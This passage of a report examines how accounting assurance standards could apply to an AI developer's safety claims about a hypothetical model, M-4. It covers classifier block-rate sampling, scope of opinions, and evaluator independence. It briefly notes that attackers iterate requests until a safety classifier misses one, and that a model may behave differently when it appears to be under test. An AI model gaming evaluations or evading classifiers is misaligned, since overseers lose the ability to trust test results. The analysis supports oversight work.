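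Before testing starts, the assurer should fix the sample size and the number of misses it will accept. If it plans to test 299 requests but extends the sample to 473 after finding one miss, a classifier that blocks 99% of disallowed requests has about a 7.6% chance of passing at one stage or the other, not 5%. If the assurer allows no misses, even a classifier that blocks 99.5% of disallowed requests would fail the 299-request test about 78% of the time.

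Rates much above 99% quickly become impractical to test this way. If one request in 10,000 is disallowed, finding 29,956 of them requires labelling about 300 million requests, more than three months of M-4's traffic at June's volume.

### Why the calculation can fail

The formula assumes that the sample is random and that future requests will resemble past ones. Attackers undermine both assumptions because they change their requests until one gets through, and that wording may then appear thousands of times the following week.

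An accurate average can hide important failures. If casual users send 98% of disallowed requests and the classifier blocks them all, while skilled attackers send the other 2% and the classifier blocks 60% of those, the overall block rate is 99.2%. Claim B is then true, even though 40% of the skilled attackers' requests succeed. A random sample of 299 disallowed requests would contain only about six from skilled attackers. If skilled attackers' share of disallowed requests rose to 10%, the overall block rate would fall to 96% without any change to the classifier.

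Labelling creates another bias. A disguised request that fools the classifier may also fool the person labelling the sample, who then marks it as allowed, so the miss isn't counted.

A fixed test set avoids the labelling problem but may not resemble real use. It may predate the latest attacks, or the developer may have trained the classifier on it. Running the same 500 requests every month for six months also does not produce 3,000 independent results. If neither the classifier nor the set has changed, the later runs mainly show that the classifier still works as it did in the first run.

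An assurer could instead hire specialists to attack the classifier with their own requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing safeguards under strong adversarial pressure, but note that the results depend on the attackers' skill. Such a test could support the assertion, for example, that four named specialists each spent 200 hours attacking the classifier and found no way past it. This is not a block rate, but a regulator might find it more useful than one.

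### Varying outputs and changing versions

M-4's outputs can vary from run to run, so if the assurer reruns the cyber tasks and M-4 solves 15 instead of 12, the developer has not necessarily misreported anything. Under the earlier assumption that M-4 always repeats its successes and has a 10% chance of solving each of the 14 tasks it failed, it would solve 15 or more in a second run about 16% of the time. The assurer should rely mainly on the saved answers to check what happened in November. Several reruns would be better evidence for a broader claim about what M-4 can usually do.

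The tested version may also differ from the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the second of their four AI Assurance Levels to check this by comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. But the same model can behave differently if its instructions, tools or filters change. If an engineer made classifier version 3 less strict in April, its block rate might fall without a change in the version number. The assurer therefore needs the settings history as well as the version name.

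A model may also behave differently when it appears to be under test, so good behaviour in an evaluation is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Right about the part, wrong about the company

An assurer can have excellent evidence about M-4 and still leave readers with a false impression of the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

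Portfolio blindness occurs when the auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system. The public version of M-4 might be well controlled while a customer's version has weaker filters or an internal version has much broader permissions. Configuration drift occurs when the auditor treats one set of settings as representative of the live service, although the live settings differ or later change.

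The third arises because safe components do not always make a safe system. M-4 might refuse a harmful request in a chat but contribute to harm as part of a system that links many steps. The fourth concerns security. A developer may protect its public service well but store the model's weights insecurely. A thief who copied the weights could then run M-4 without the classifier, however well the classifier had performed in tests.

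Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis. That makes sense for anyone who wants to know how dangerous the company's activities are, but it does not make an opinion on claim A wrong. ISAE 3000 allows an engagement on one part of a wider subject, and examining everything would take far more time and access. As a practical compromise, the developer could list every version of M-4 in use, including internal ones, and state which versions each assertion covers. The assurer could check the list against records of computing use. Readers would then at least know which versions the opinion did not cover.

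### Periods, dates and later events

Evidence for claim B is harder to obtain because the claim covers six months, while claim A concerns a single test in one week. Six monthly tests show how the classifier performed on six days out of 181. To draw a conclusion about the days in between, the assurer needs evidence that nobody changed the settings, or that the developer recorded every change and someone checked its effect. A developer that wants an opinion on a whole period should appoint the assurer before the period starts, so that the assurer can observe the controls and make sure the company keeps the right logs.

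The work also takes time. If claim B's period ends on 30 June and the assurer signs its report on 15 September, the assurer has to consider relevant events up to the day it signs. If it emerged in August that a March outage had lasted two days longer than the developer reported, that would affect the claim directly. If the developer replaced the classifier on 1 September, that would not make the claim about January to June false, but readers might wrongly assume that the opinion covered the new classifier.

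After the report date, the assurer has no duty to keep testing, but it must respond appropriately if it learns of a fact that might have changed the report had it known in time. If the developer finds the missing outage record in October, the assurer may need to discuss it with the developer or take other action. An attack invented in October is different, because the assurer could not have known about it in September.

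Yet the new attack could matter more to readers than the old outage. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about governance to last longest and assurance about models to go out of date fastest, because attack techniques and models keep changing. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and safety settings, and downgrade the conclusion automatically after a material change. They acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. Even a simple rule would help, such as marking the opinion on claim B as out of date as soon as the developer replaces version 3.

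### Whether any evidence could support claim D

Claim D is that the catastrophic risk from M-4 is low. Sceptics could object that no evidence could ever support this claim, because catastrophes are too rare to count. Under the sampling formula, an assurer would need 299 comparable releases without a catastrophe to show from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one release in 100 causes one. No such record exists, and the next model would probably not be comparable to earlier ones anyway.

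Auditors can also judge a risk by testing the model, without relying on a count of past disasters. If M-4 repeatedly fails at steps that a serious cyberattack requires, even with its safeguards removed and skilled people trying to draw out its abilities, that is evidence that it adds little to the risk of such an attack. ISAE 3000 does not require conclusive evidence, and one example Brundage and colleagues give of a conclusion for an audit report is that the auditor agrees the company's models currently pose a low risk.

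The objection is more convincing against the breadth of claim D. Evidence about cyberattacks does not cover biological weapons, and evidence about both does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. An assurer could more easily support "low" for a particular route to harm, under stated conditions, than for catastrophe in general.

The rewritten claim D avoids the problem because it describes only how the safety board reached its judgement. Minutes showing that the board discussed the unfavourable test results would be good evidence that it reached the judgement properly. Evidence that the judgement is true would have to come from other sources, such as attacks on the model, incidents in use, or independent experts who reach their own view from the same material.

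Following a proper process is stronger evidence that a conclusion is true when the process gets the answer right more often. If ten of 100 models are high-risk, and a proper assessment identifies six of them and raises no false alarms, it would rate 94 models as low-risk. Four of those 94 (4.3%) would actually be high-risk, compared with 10% of all the models. If the assessment identified only one of the ten, nine of the 99 models it rated as low-risk (9.1%) would be high-risk. An assurer could confirm in either case that the developer followed the process, but could not determine from the minutes how many high-risk models the process misses.

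### When the developer refuses access

Developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse access to evidence. Logs may contain users' private conversations, and model weights are valuable to thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material. Such access could be enough if the assurer can still choose what to inspect. If the developer will not reveal a classifier's settings, for example, the assurer might get enough evidence by sending its own requests to the live service. Under ISAE 3000, being unable to perform one procedure is not a scope limitation if another provides sufficient appropriate evidence.

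If no other evidence is sufficient, the assurer's options depend on when the restriction arises. Before accepting the engagement, it must decline if it believes limits imposed by the commissioning party would prevent it from reaching a conclusion, unless the law requires it to proceed. After accepting, it can issue a qualified conclusion, disclaim a conclusion or withdraw, as it can when missing representations leave it short of evidence. A lack of evidence for reasonable assurance does not justify switching to limited assurance. The assurer must also consider what a deliberate restriction implies for the rest of the engagement, since a developer that withholds the April logs may have withheld other records.

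Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Under ISAE 3000, a refusal can count as evidence, but missing evidence alone leads to a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer, not to a finding that the claim is false. An assurer who treated every unexplained refusal as proof of a failure would discourage concealment but would sometimes report failures that had not happened.

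## What an assurance opinion would certify

After gathering its evidence, the assurer writes a report for people who saw none of the work. Many of them will read only the conclusion, but its meaning depends on the paragraphs around it.

### The parts of the report

The IAASB prescribes no layout for an assurance report under ISAE 3000, but it lists what the report must contain. Besides a title, an addressee, a signature, a date and a location, an invented report on claim A might include the following:

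| Part | Content for claim A |
|---|---|
| Scope | The level of assurance, the version of M-4, the test dates and the developer's statement of the score |
| Criteria | The scoring rules, the limit of one attempt per task and the threshold of 20, with a note that the developer wrote them |
| Specific purpose | A warning that the criteria serve the developer's framework, so the score may not suit other uses, such as comparing M-4 with a rival's model |
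| Responsibilities | The developer answers for M-4 and the score, and the assurer for the conclusion |
| Inherent limitations | M-4's outputs vary, so another run could give a different score |
| Standards | ISAE 3000, and the ethics and quality-control rules that the assurer follows |
| Work done | The assurer re-scored the 40 saved answers and compared the test log with records of computing use |
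| Conclusion | The assurer's opinion on the statement |

The summary of the work matters most in limited assurance, because "nothing has come to our attention" means little unless readers know where the assurer looked. The summary must state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The assurer may also list things it didn't do, such as tracing requests from billing records to the classifier's screening log.

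The assurer can add findings and recommendations if it keeps them separate from the conclusion. If it thought a threshold of 20 tasks was too high, for example, it could recommend a lower one and still give a clean opinion on the score. It can also disclose its materiality limits, so readers know how much the true score could differ from 12 without affecting a clean opinion.

A developer might prefer to show a badge saying "independently assured". ISAE 3000 allows symbols only if the written report is readily available wherever they appear, for instance through a link.

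### Model conclusions for claims A to C

The conclusions below are invented. For claim B, they cover the monthly tests of the classifier, because the earlier examples covered whether it was running. Each limited assurance conclusion would begin "Based on the procedures we performed and the evidence we obtained".

| Claim | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| A | In our opinion, the developer's statement that M-4 solved 12 of the 40 tasks in suite 2.3, against a threshold of 20, is fairly stated in all material respects. | …nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's statement that M-4 solved 12 of the 40 tasks in suite 2.3, against a threshold of 20, is not fairly stated in all material respects. |
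| B | In our opinion, the developer's statement that classifier version 3 blocked at least 99% of the requests in test set 7 in each month from January to June 2026 is fairly stated in all material respects. | …nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's statement about the monthly results of classifier version 3 on test set 7 is not fairly stated in all material respects. |
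| C | In our opinion, from 1 November 2025 to 30 June 2026 the developer complied, in all material respects, with requirements 1 to 14 of version 3 of its framework in testing, releasing and monitoring M-4. | …nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer did not comply, in all material respects, with those requirements during that period. |

An accountant working under the American standards probably could not give the limited assurance conclusion on claim C, because those standards restrict reviews of compliance.

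### Why claim D needs different wording

An assurer would refuse to give an opinion on claim D, that the catastrophic risk from M-4 is low, because the claim does not define "low". Brown makes the same point about the claim "The system is fair", which an auditor cannot examine until someone specifies, for instance, how far selection rates may differ between demographic groups.

ISAE 3000 suggests a way to recast the claim. In its example of an opinion on a financial forecast, the practitioner concludes that the company "properly prepared" the forecast using the stated criteria. That opinion does not promise that the profits will arrive. If section 6 of the developer's framework sets out a method for assessing risk, an assurer could write something similar:

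> In our opinion, the developer's 24 November 2025 assessment of the catastrophic risk from M-4 is properly prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with section 6 of its framework. We express no opinion on whether the risk is low.

The standard does not require that last sentence, but without it many readers would probably assume that the assurer agreed with the assessment.

### Four propositions that readers may confuse

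A reader who hears that M-4's safety report received a clean opinion could take this to mean any of four things:

- The report states its findings correctly.
- The developer followed its framework.
- The framework is adequate.
- The model is safe.

Opinions on claims A and B support only the statement that the findings they name are correct. An opinion on claim C supports the statement that the developer followed its framework. None of these opinions covers whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe.

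The assurer must judge whether the criteria are suitable, and its report may mention that it did so. Criteria can be suitable for measuring what a developer did even if they require too little of the developer. Judging them suitable is therefore not the same as approving the framework, though readers could mistake it for that.

A developer can follow its framework and still release a dangerous model. It could also break half the framework's rules and release a harmless one, in which case the assurer would have to criticise the developer's conduct despite finding nothing wrong with the model.

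A clean opinion on compliance is still some evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how confident the reader is that the framework is adequate. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer followed its framework and, independently, a 50% chance that the framework is adequate. If both are true, the reader puts the chance that M-4 is safe at 95%, and otherwise at 60%. The overall chance that M-4 is safe is then 74%, and a clean opinion that raises the reader's confidence in compliance to 98% increases it only to about 77%. If the reader were instead 90% confident that the framework is adequate, the same opinion would raise the chance from about 85% to 91%.

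### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

An assurer that finds a material misstatement gives a qualified conclusion, or an adverse one if the misstatement is pervasive. If it lacks the evidence it needs and does not withdraw, it gives a qualified conclusion, or a disclaimer if the problem is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it extends beyond specific aspects of the information, affects a substantial proportion of it, or concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to understanding it.

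Suppose requirement 9 of the developer's framework is to test internal versions of M-4 before employees use them, and the developer skipped the test for one version. The assurer could give a **qualified opinion**, concluding that, except for this failure, the developer complied with requirements 1 to 14 in all material respects.

The assurer would give an **adverse** conclusion if M-4 had really solved 21 tasks and the developer refused to correct the reported 12. The assurer would write that, because of the significance of the scoring errors, the developer's statement does not present M-4's result fairly. An adverse conclusion has the same direct wording at both levels of assurance.

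**Disclaimer.** Suppose a server failure destroyed all the saved answers from the November test, and there is no other record of how M-4 performed. The assurer would write that it could not obtain enough evidence to form a conclusion and therefore expresses none. A disclaimer does not imply that the score was wrong. If the failure had destroyed only two answers, both recorded as unsuccessful, the true score could be no higher than 14, and the assurer might not need to modify its conclusion.

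An emphasis-of-matter paragraph leaves the conclusion unmodified. The assurer uses it to point to something the developer has already disclosed and that readers need in order to understand the information. For example, if the developer disclosed beside claim B that it had replaced classifier version 3 on 1 September, the assurer could draw attention to the change so that readers don't apply the result to the new classifier.

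An emphasis of matter paragraph cannot make up for a missing disclosure. If a developer had published only the lowest of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the assurer could not have used the paragraph to draw attention to the others. If the omission was material, the assurer would have had to modify its conclusion.

Readers may never see unfavourable conclusions. ISAE 3000 binds the practitioner, not the client, so a developer that commissions an engagement voluntarily could keep an adverse report private unless a law or contract requires publication. If developers did this often, published opinions would make the industry look better than assurers had found it. A developer that wants readers to trust its clean opinions could commit, before the work starts, to publishing the report whatever its conclusion.

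### Restricted-use and general-use reports

An assurer can restrict a report to particular users or issue it for general use. A report on M-4's biological-weapons test might go only to a regulator, while one on claim A could be for general use.

American accountants issue both detailed and summary SOC reports. A SOC 2 report describes the controls and the accountant's tests in detail, and usually goes to customers and others who know the system. A SOC 3 report covers similar subjects more briefly and is meant for general use. In the Journal of Accountancy, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware says that most people presenting the results of AI evaluations to customers produce something like a summary SOC 3.

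That format would be easy to read, but the public would get the conclusion without most of the detail needed to judge it. Readers of a restricted report can see the detail, but the developer may still boast in public about a report that the public cannot read. The engagement contract could prohibit this, or require the assurer's approval for any public reference to the report.

Publishing a report for general use does not by itself make the assurer legally responsible to everyone who reads it. Local law and the facts of the case would determine whether someone harmed after relying on the opinion could sue the assurer.

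### The expectation gap

Auditors have known since the 1970s that users may expect more from an audit than it provides, a difference they call the expectation gap. Experiments on sustainability reports have tested one part of this gap: whether readers adjust their confidence to the level of assurance.

Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, recruited 117 MBA students to stand in for non-professional investors and 110 auditors with an average of 8.7 years' experience. Participants read a fictional electronics company's disclosure about its water use, with an assurance report at one of the two levels. They then rated their confidence that the disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete, on scales from 1 to 11. The average ratings were:

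| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |

The students were less confident at the lower assurance level, but their confidence fell only about half as much as the auditors' did. The two groups differed significantly only for limited assurance. This cannot prove that the students were too confident, because the auditors' ratings do not measure how reliable the disclosure was. Participants also had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before continuing, so ordinary readers, who face no such check, may be less likely to notice the difference between levels.

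Other experiments disagree about whether readers prefer the higher level. In *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023) gave 436 American non-professional investors either separate assurance reports on financial and sustainability information or a combined one. With separate reports, participants found the sustainability information more credible under limited assurance than under reasonable assurance. With a combined report, the level made no difference. Perhaps some readers take the limited-assurance wording, "nothing has come to our attention", to mean that a search found no problems, and read "in our opinion", the reasonable-assurance wording, as a personal view.

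Sheldon and Jenkins (2020), in *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance*, recruited 153 Americans with general business knowledge through an online crowdsourcing service. Each read a fictional company's report on its greenhouse-gas emissions, which were either better or worse than the industry average. The report came with no assurance, limited assurance or reasonable assurance. Overall, neither the presence nor the level of assurance affected how believable participants found the report. But when the results were good, participants found the report more believable with limited assurance than with none, while reasonable assurance made no such difference. This exception matters for AI because a developer seeking an assurance opinion will usually have good results to report.

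*Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) describes an experiment with 87 MBA and DBA students in Egypt. The researchers explained the levels of assurance at the start, but excluded 39 participants (45%) who then misidentified the level they were shown. The other 48 reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance, though this result may be less informative than the number of exclusions. It is weak evidence about readers in general because it leaves out the people who were confused. Everyone also saw limited assurance first, so the order might explain part of the difference.

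None of these participants judged an AI safety report. A regulator with technical staff might do better than an MBA student, and a member of the public frightened by news about AI might do worse. The experiments also tested confidence in one disclosure, so they do not show whether readers would mistake an accurate test score for proof that a model is safe.

### Whether a narrow opinion gives false comfort

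Critics of limited assurance worry that it reassures people too much. Bhaskar and colleagues quote Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, warning that it "may convey a false sense of comfort". For AI, the same objection applies to narrow opinions at either level of assurance. If M-4's safety report makes 50 claims and the assurer examined only claim A, the assurer's name may still make all 50 look more trustworthy.

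Readers might even have reason to trust the other 49 claims less. If the developer could have obtained an opinion on any of the 50 and chose the one with the best evidence, the choice suggests that the evidence for the others is weaker. But few readers will draw this inference unless they know which claims the developer could have submitted for examination.

Plainer wording is the easiest remedy. The assurer could write, "We checked one test score. We did not check whether M-4 is safe." Sheldon and Jenkins cite a 2012 experiment by Low and Boo in which statements contrasting the two levels of assurance helped less-informed readers tell them apart. But the limited assurance reports that Bhaskar and colleagues used included such a statement, and the students were still more confident than the auditors. Better wording will probably reduce the problem but not remove it.

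A developer could also mark the assured passages in its report. According to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, the assurance statements for Coca-Cola's 2022 sustainability report list the assured indicators in appendices. A mark beside each assured claim would work better for a safety report, because readers would not have to look up which claims were assured. Marking the unassured claims might help too, since Sheldon and Jenkins warn that people may believe a report is assured when it isn't. If the assurer gave reasonable assurance on some claims and limited assurance on others, the marks would also need to show the level. Sheldon (2016) notes in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances* that accountants were already issuing such hybrid reports on corporate responsibility a decade ago.

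Readers could not tell from the wording or the marks what the developer left out. To cover omissions, the assurer would have to give an opinion on whether the disclosure is complete. The developer could assert that its report includes the result of every dangerous-capability evaluation of M-4 completed by 24 November 2025. The assurer would then check the logs and records of computing use for tests missing from the report. Readers could take a clean opinion as assurance that the developer had not published claim A while hiding a worse result from another test.

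This is the best of the three replies, because it addresses the developer's choice of what to report instead of relying on readers to account for it. It would cost more than an opinion on one score, and it would not cover tests the developer never ran. A developer that expected a bad result could skip the test and still truthfully say it had disclosed everything. To prevent that, the developer would have to publish a list of planned evaluations before testing began and let the assurer check that it completed them all.

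## Independence, competence and oversight of the assurer

Readers have little reason to trust a clean opinion on claim A if the assurer loses money whenever M-4 looks dangerous, or if the assurer does not understand the test it checked. They cannot detect either problem from the wording of the conclusion. Accountants rely on ethics rules, qualifications and inspections to prevent both problems, but a developer can also hire an outside evaluator who is not subject to any of these.

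### Independence of mind and in appearance

The international ethics code for accountants divides independence into two parts. An assurer has independence of mind if nothing compromises its professional judgement in reaching a conclusion. It has independence in appearance if it avoids circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt its integrity, objectivity or scepticism. A partner whose sister runs the developer's safety team might judge M-4 fairly, but few outsiders would trust the result.

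Nobody can inspect an assurer's state of mind, so most of the detailed independence rules restrict circumstances that outsiders could check. The rules for engagements under ISAE 3000 are in Part 4B of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code (IESBA, 2025). The firm must be independent of the developer even if a regulator or an insurer commissions the work. A firm that audits the developer's accounts must also follow the rules for financial audits.

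### What the ethics codes forbid

| Tie | Rule in Part 4B | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | The firm, its team members and their immediate families may not own shares in the client directly, or hold a material stake indirectly. | A team member's husband owns shares in M-4's developer. |
| Management role | The firm may not take on a management responsibility related to the subject matter. | The firm hosts the only copy of the classifier's screening log. |
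| Self-review | The firm must decline the engagement if its earlier work creates a threat that it cannot reduce to an acceptable level. | The firm tuned the classifier that it would now examine. |
| Contingent fee | The fee may not depend on the result. | The developer promises a bonus for a clean opinion. |
| Close business relationship | The firm may not have one unless any financial interest is immaterial and the relationship is insignificant. | The firm and the developer sell a joint product. |

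A firm can still advise a client as long as the client's management makes the decisions. For example, the firm could recommend a stricter classifier for M-4, but deciding whether to install it would be a management responsibility.

The assurer has to be independent during both the engagement and the period the developer's statement describes. Claim B covers January to June 2026. If a firm tuned the classifier in February and the developer asked it in July to be the assurer, the firm would have to address the threat to its independence from the February work before accepting.

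American accountants follow the AICPA's code, which restricts similar ties. Most of its independence guidance assumes a financial audit, although the guidance applies to every attestation engagement, according to Mullins in *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements*. Revisions for engagements starting on or after 15 June 2026 add examples for other subjects and replace "period covered by the financial statements" with "period covered by the attest report". They clarify the existing requirements without changing how the AICPA intends them to apply. *Professional Standards Spotlight* (2026), from NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, notes that the new definition includes examples of how the period can vary. For claim A, the period might be only the five days of the November test. The revisions complete the first of the project's five phases, according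 to Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC exposure draft seeks to clarify requirements for SSAE engagements*.

Another American change matters for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. WICPA's *PEEC releases guidance on attest client association* (2025) explains that, since 15 September 2026, the AICPA's code has generally prohibited people covered by the independence rules from working for a client at the same time. The AICPA has also limited firms' ability to lend staff to such clients, the Journal of Accountancy reports. Having a desk and a login at the developer is not employment, but if an accountant began taking instructions from the developer's managers, the arrangement could start to look like a staff loan.

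### Accenture and Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) calls this "independent evaluation" and says each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years.

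Accenture was already a commercial partner of Anthropic. In December 2025, they announced a partnership that includes a shared business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says their first joint product helps chief information officers put Claude Code, its programming tool, at the centre of software development.

IESBA's examples of a close business relationship include combining a firm's services with a client's products and marketing the package under both names. Accenture and Anthropic's joint product seems to fit. An accounting firm with the same relationship could sign an ISAE 3000 report on Anthropic's safety claims only if the relationship were insignificant, which would be hard to argue about a business group with its own name and products. Accenture has not broken any rule, because neither company has described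 the work as an ISAE 3000 engagement. But the reason for the rule still applies, because Accenture earns money when businesses adopt Claude and could lose sales if Claude were found to be dangerous.

Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It says that Faculty has tested models for some of the world's leading AI laboratories, and few organisations have that experience. Accenture is also too large to depend on one client's fees. Even if Anthropic paid it $1 billion over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

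Faculty had worked directly with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety before Accenture agreed to buy it, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). If that work helped shape a safeguard that Faculty now tests, Faculty would be reviewing its own work. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a list of Faculty's earlier projects.

Anthropic plans to add evaluators besides Accenture, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More evaluators would make it harder for one to soften a finding unnoticed. But Accenture would have the opposite conflict of interest when it examined a rival's model, because a harsh report might help it sell Claude.

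### The Big Four's ties to developers

Some accounting firms have similar ties. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 of its people and is training 15,000 of them for a Claude certification, according to Anthropic. The two companies also plan to build AI products for regulated industries. PwC belongs to the Claude Partner Network, along with Deloitte and Accenture, and Anthropic describes these partnerships as one way Claude reaches the world's largest enterprises.

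Some of these ties are more serious than others. A firm that buys Claude at ordinary prices is a customer, and a large assurer that bought nothing from any AI developer would be hard to find. IESBA's examples of a close business relationship include jointly developing products for sale and reselling a client's product. Membership of a partner network could be either kind of relationship, depending on the contract's terms on referrals, shared revenue and joint marketing.

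The ban on close business relationships applies to the firm as well as to its team members, so a firm cannot avoid the problem by giving the engagement to staff who never work with Claude. If another firm in the same international network has the relationship, the assurer must evaluate and address any threat to its independence that it knows of. A Big Four firm may therefore have to choose between selling a developer's products and giving opinions on that developer's safety claims.

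### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want every frontier developer to embed evaluators. They would exclude from this role any organisation that a frontier developer owns or governs, that has "other significant commercial business" with one, or that accepts payment that depends on its findings.

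The letter's condition on commercial business is stricter than Part 4B of the code. An accounting firm with a large tax contract at a developer might be able to examine the developer's safety claims under the code if it could keep the threat to its independence at an acceptable level, but the contract alone would disqualify it under the letter. The letter is less specific about personal shareholdings, which fall under a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts. It also does not define "significant", although Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would probably count.

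Several signatories work for specialist evaluators such as METR, Transluce and FAR.AI, which would face less competition if developers could not hire large consulting firms. This interest does not make the condition wrong, and many of the other signatories are academics. But the condition would exclude firms with many staff at a time when few people can do the work. A developer could limit this loss by deciding early which large firm to keep as a possible assurer and not signing a sales alliance with it.

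### The gap in the White House accord

In late September 2026, leaders of major AI developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House committing their companies to use outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity and AI assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who qualifies to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

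She wants the signatories to set minimum qualifications, require assessors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins, and submit the work to independent quality review. The article discloses that Schellman sells the accredited AI assurance she recommends, so the company would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms.

The Accenture arrangement illustrates her point about the missing definitions, which does not depend on her motives. Nothing she describes in the accord would stop Anthropic from counting Accenture as its outside evaluator, although the letter's signatories would reject that and an accounting firm with the same ties probably could not sign an ISAE 3000 report. Her proposal for accreditation needs more caution. Accreditation can show that a firm follows recognised procedures, but its value for frontier models would depend on whether the accrediting body could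 tell good model tests from bad ones.

### When the developer pays

The company being examined usually chooses and pays the assurer, an arrangement sometimes called "auditee pays". IESBA accepts this but treats any fee negotiated with and paid by the client as a threat to independence. It also expects the assurer to collect its fees before issuing the report, because an assurer still waiting for payment has more to lose from an unwelcome conclusion.

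Banning contingent fees does not remove the incentive to give a clean opinion, because a firm that gives an adverse one may not be hired again. As an invented example, suppose an assurer makes a profit of $500,000 a year from M-4's developer and expects to keep the work for eight more years. An adverse opinion that ended the relationship would cost it $4 million. If a wrongly clean opinion had only a 5% chance of coming to light, a purely self-interested firm would give the adverse opinion only if exposure would cost it more than $80 million ($4 million ÷ 5%). Most accountants also care about doing the job properly, which this calculation leaves out.

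To limit this pressure in financial auditing, regulators and standard-setters watch for firms that earn more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client, as Brundage and colleagues explain. That benchmark is hard to apply to AI because there are so few frontier developers. A specialist firm whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would earn 20% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings.

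They would prefer to change who pays, and want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but says funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

A pool would help only if the developers paying into it could not choose the assurer. If each developer picked its own firm and the pool paid the bill, firms would still compete to please developers. A regulator could instead appoint the assurer for a fixed term that the developer could not end early. That would remove most of the $4 million loss in the example, but it could expose the assurer to political pressure, especially if the government wanted a national company to release its model quickly.

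Changing who pays for assurance would also not remove conflicts arising from a firm's other business with the developer. Under Part 4B, a firm that earns a large share of its fees from a developer has a conflict even if someone else pays for the assurance work. For example, if a public fund paid Accenture to evaluate Claude, Accenture would still profit from selling Claude.

Charitable funding means that developers do not pay the assurer, but doubts about its independence can remain. Anthropic is discussing an arrangement in which METR would fund its own participation. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Independence also depends on who controls the text. Tom's Guide reports that METR assessed Claude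 Opus 5.5 without payment, but that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

### Accountants and model evaluators

Accountants know how to test records, judge whether evidence is sufficient and document their work so others can check it. Model evaluators know how to draw out a model's abilities and recognise a badly designed test. On claim A, an accountant might find that a run is missing from the log, while an evaluator might notice that the developer gave M-4 such poor tools that even a complete log would understate the model's abilities. Desai makes a similar comparison and adds that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

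Team members and outside experts can supply much of the expertise the engagement needs, but one partner must take responsibility for the conclusion. ISAE 3000 requires that partner to have assurance skills gained through extensive training and practice, and to know enough about the subject to accept that responsibility. For claim A, the partner would not need to be able to write an exploit, but should know to ask how much M-4's score rises when it gets ten attempts at each task, and should not sign without understanding the answer.

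Brundage and colleagues also want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and any work by subcontractors. A large professional services firm could lead the audit and hire specialist evaluators, or several organisations could form a consortium. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might become a front for a subcontractor that does all the real work. One test would be to ask the lead auditor to explain, without the subcontractor present, what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

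Share ownership makes mixed teams harder to assemble. Because so many experts own shares in frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues would ban direct holdings in the audited company only for lead auditors and require everyone else to disclose theirs. Part 4B is stricter, since no member of the assurance team may hold shares in the client directly. A former employee of M-4's developer who still owned shares would have to sell them or leave the team, and selling can be slow when the company is private. An outside expert might not count as a team member, but the assurer would still have to evaluate the expert's objectivity. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has revised its own definition of the team to clarify the exclusions, effective 15 December 2026.

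### Whether a non-accountant can use ISAE 3000

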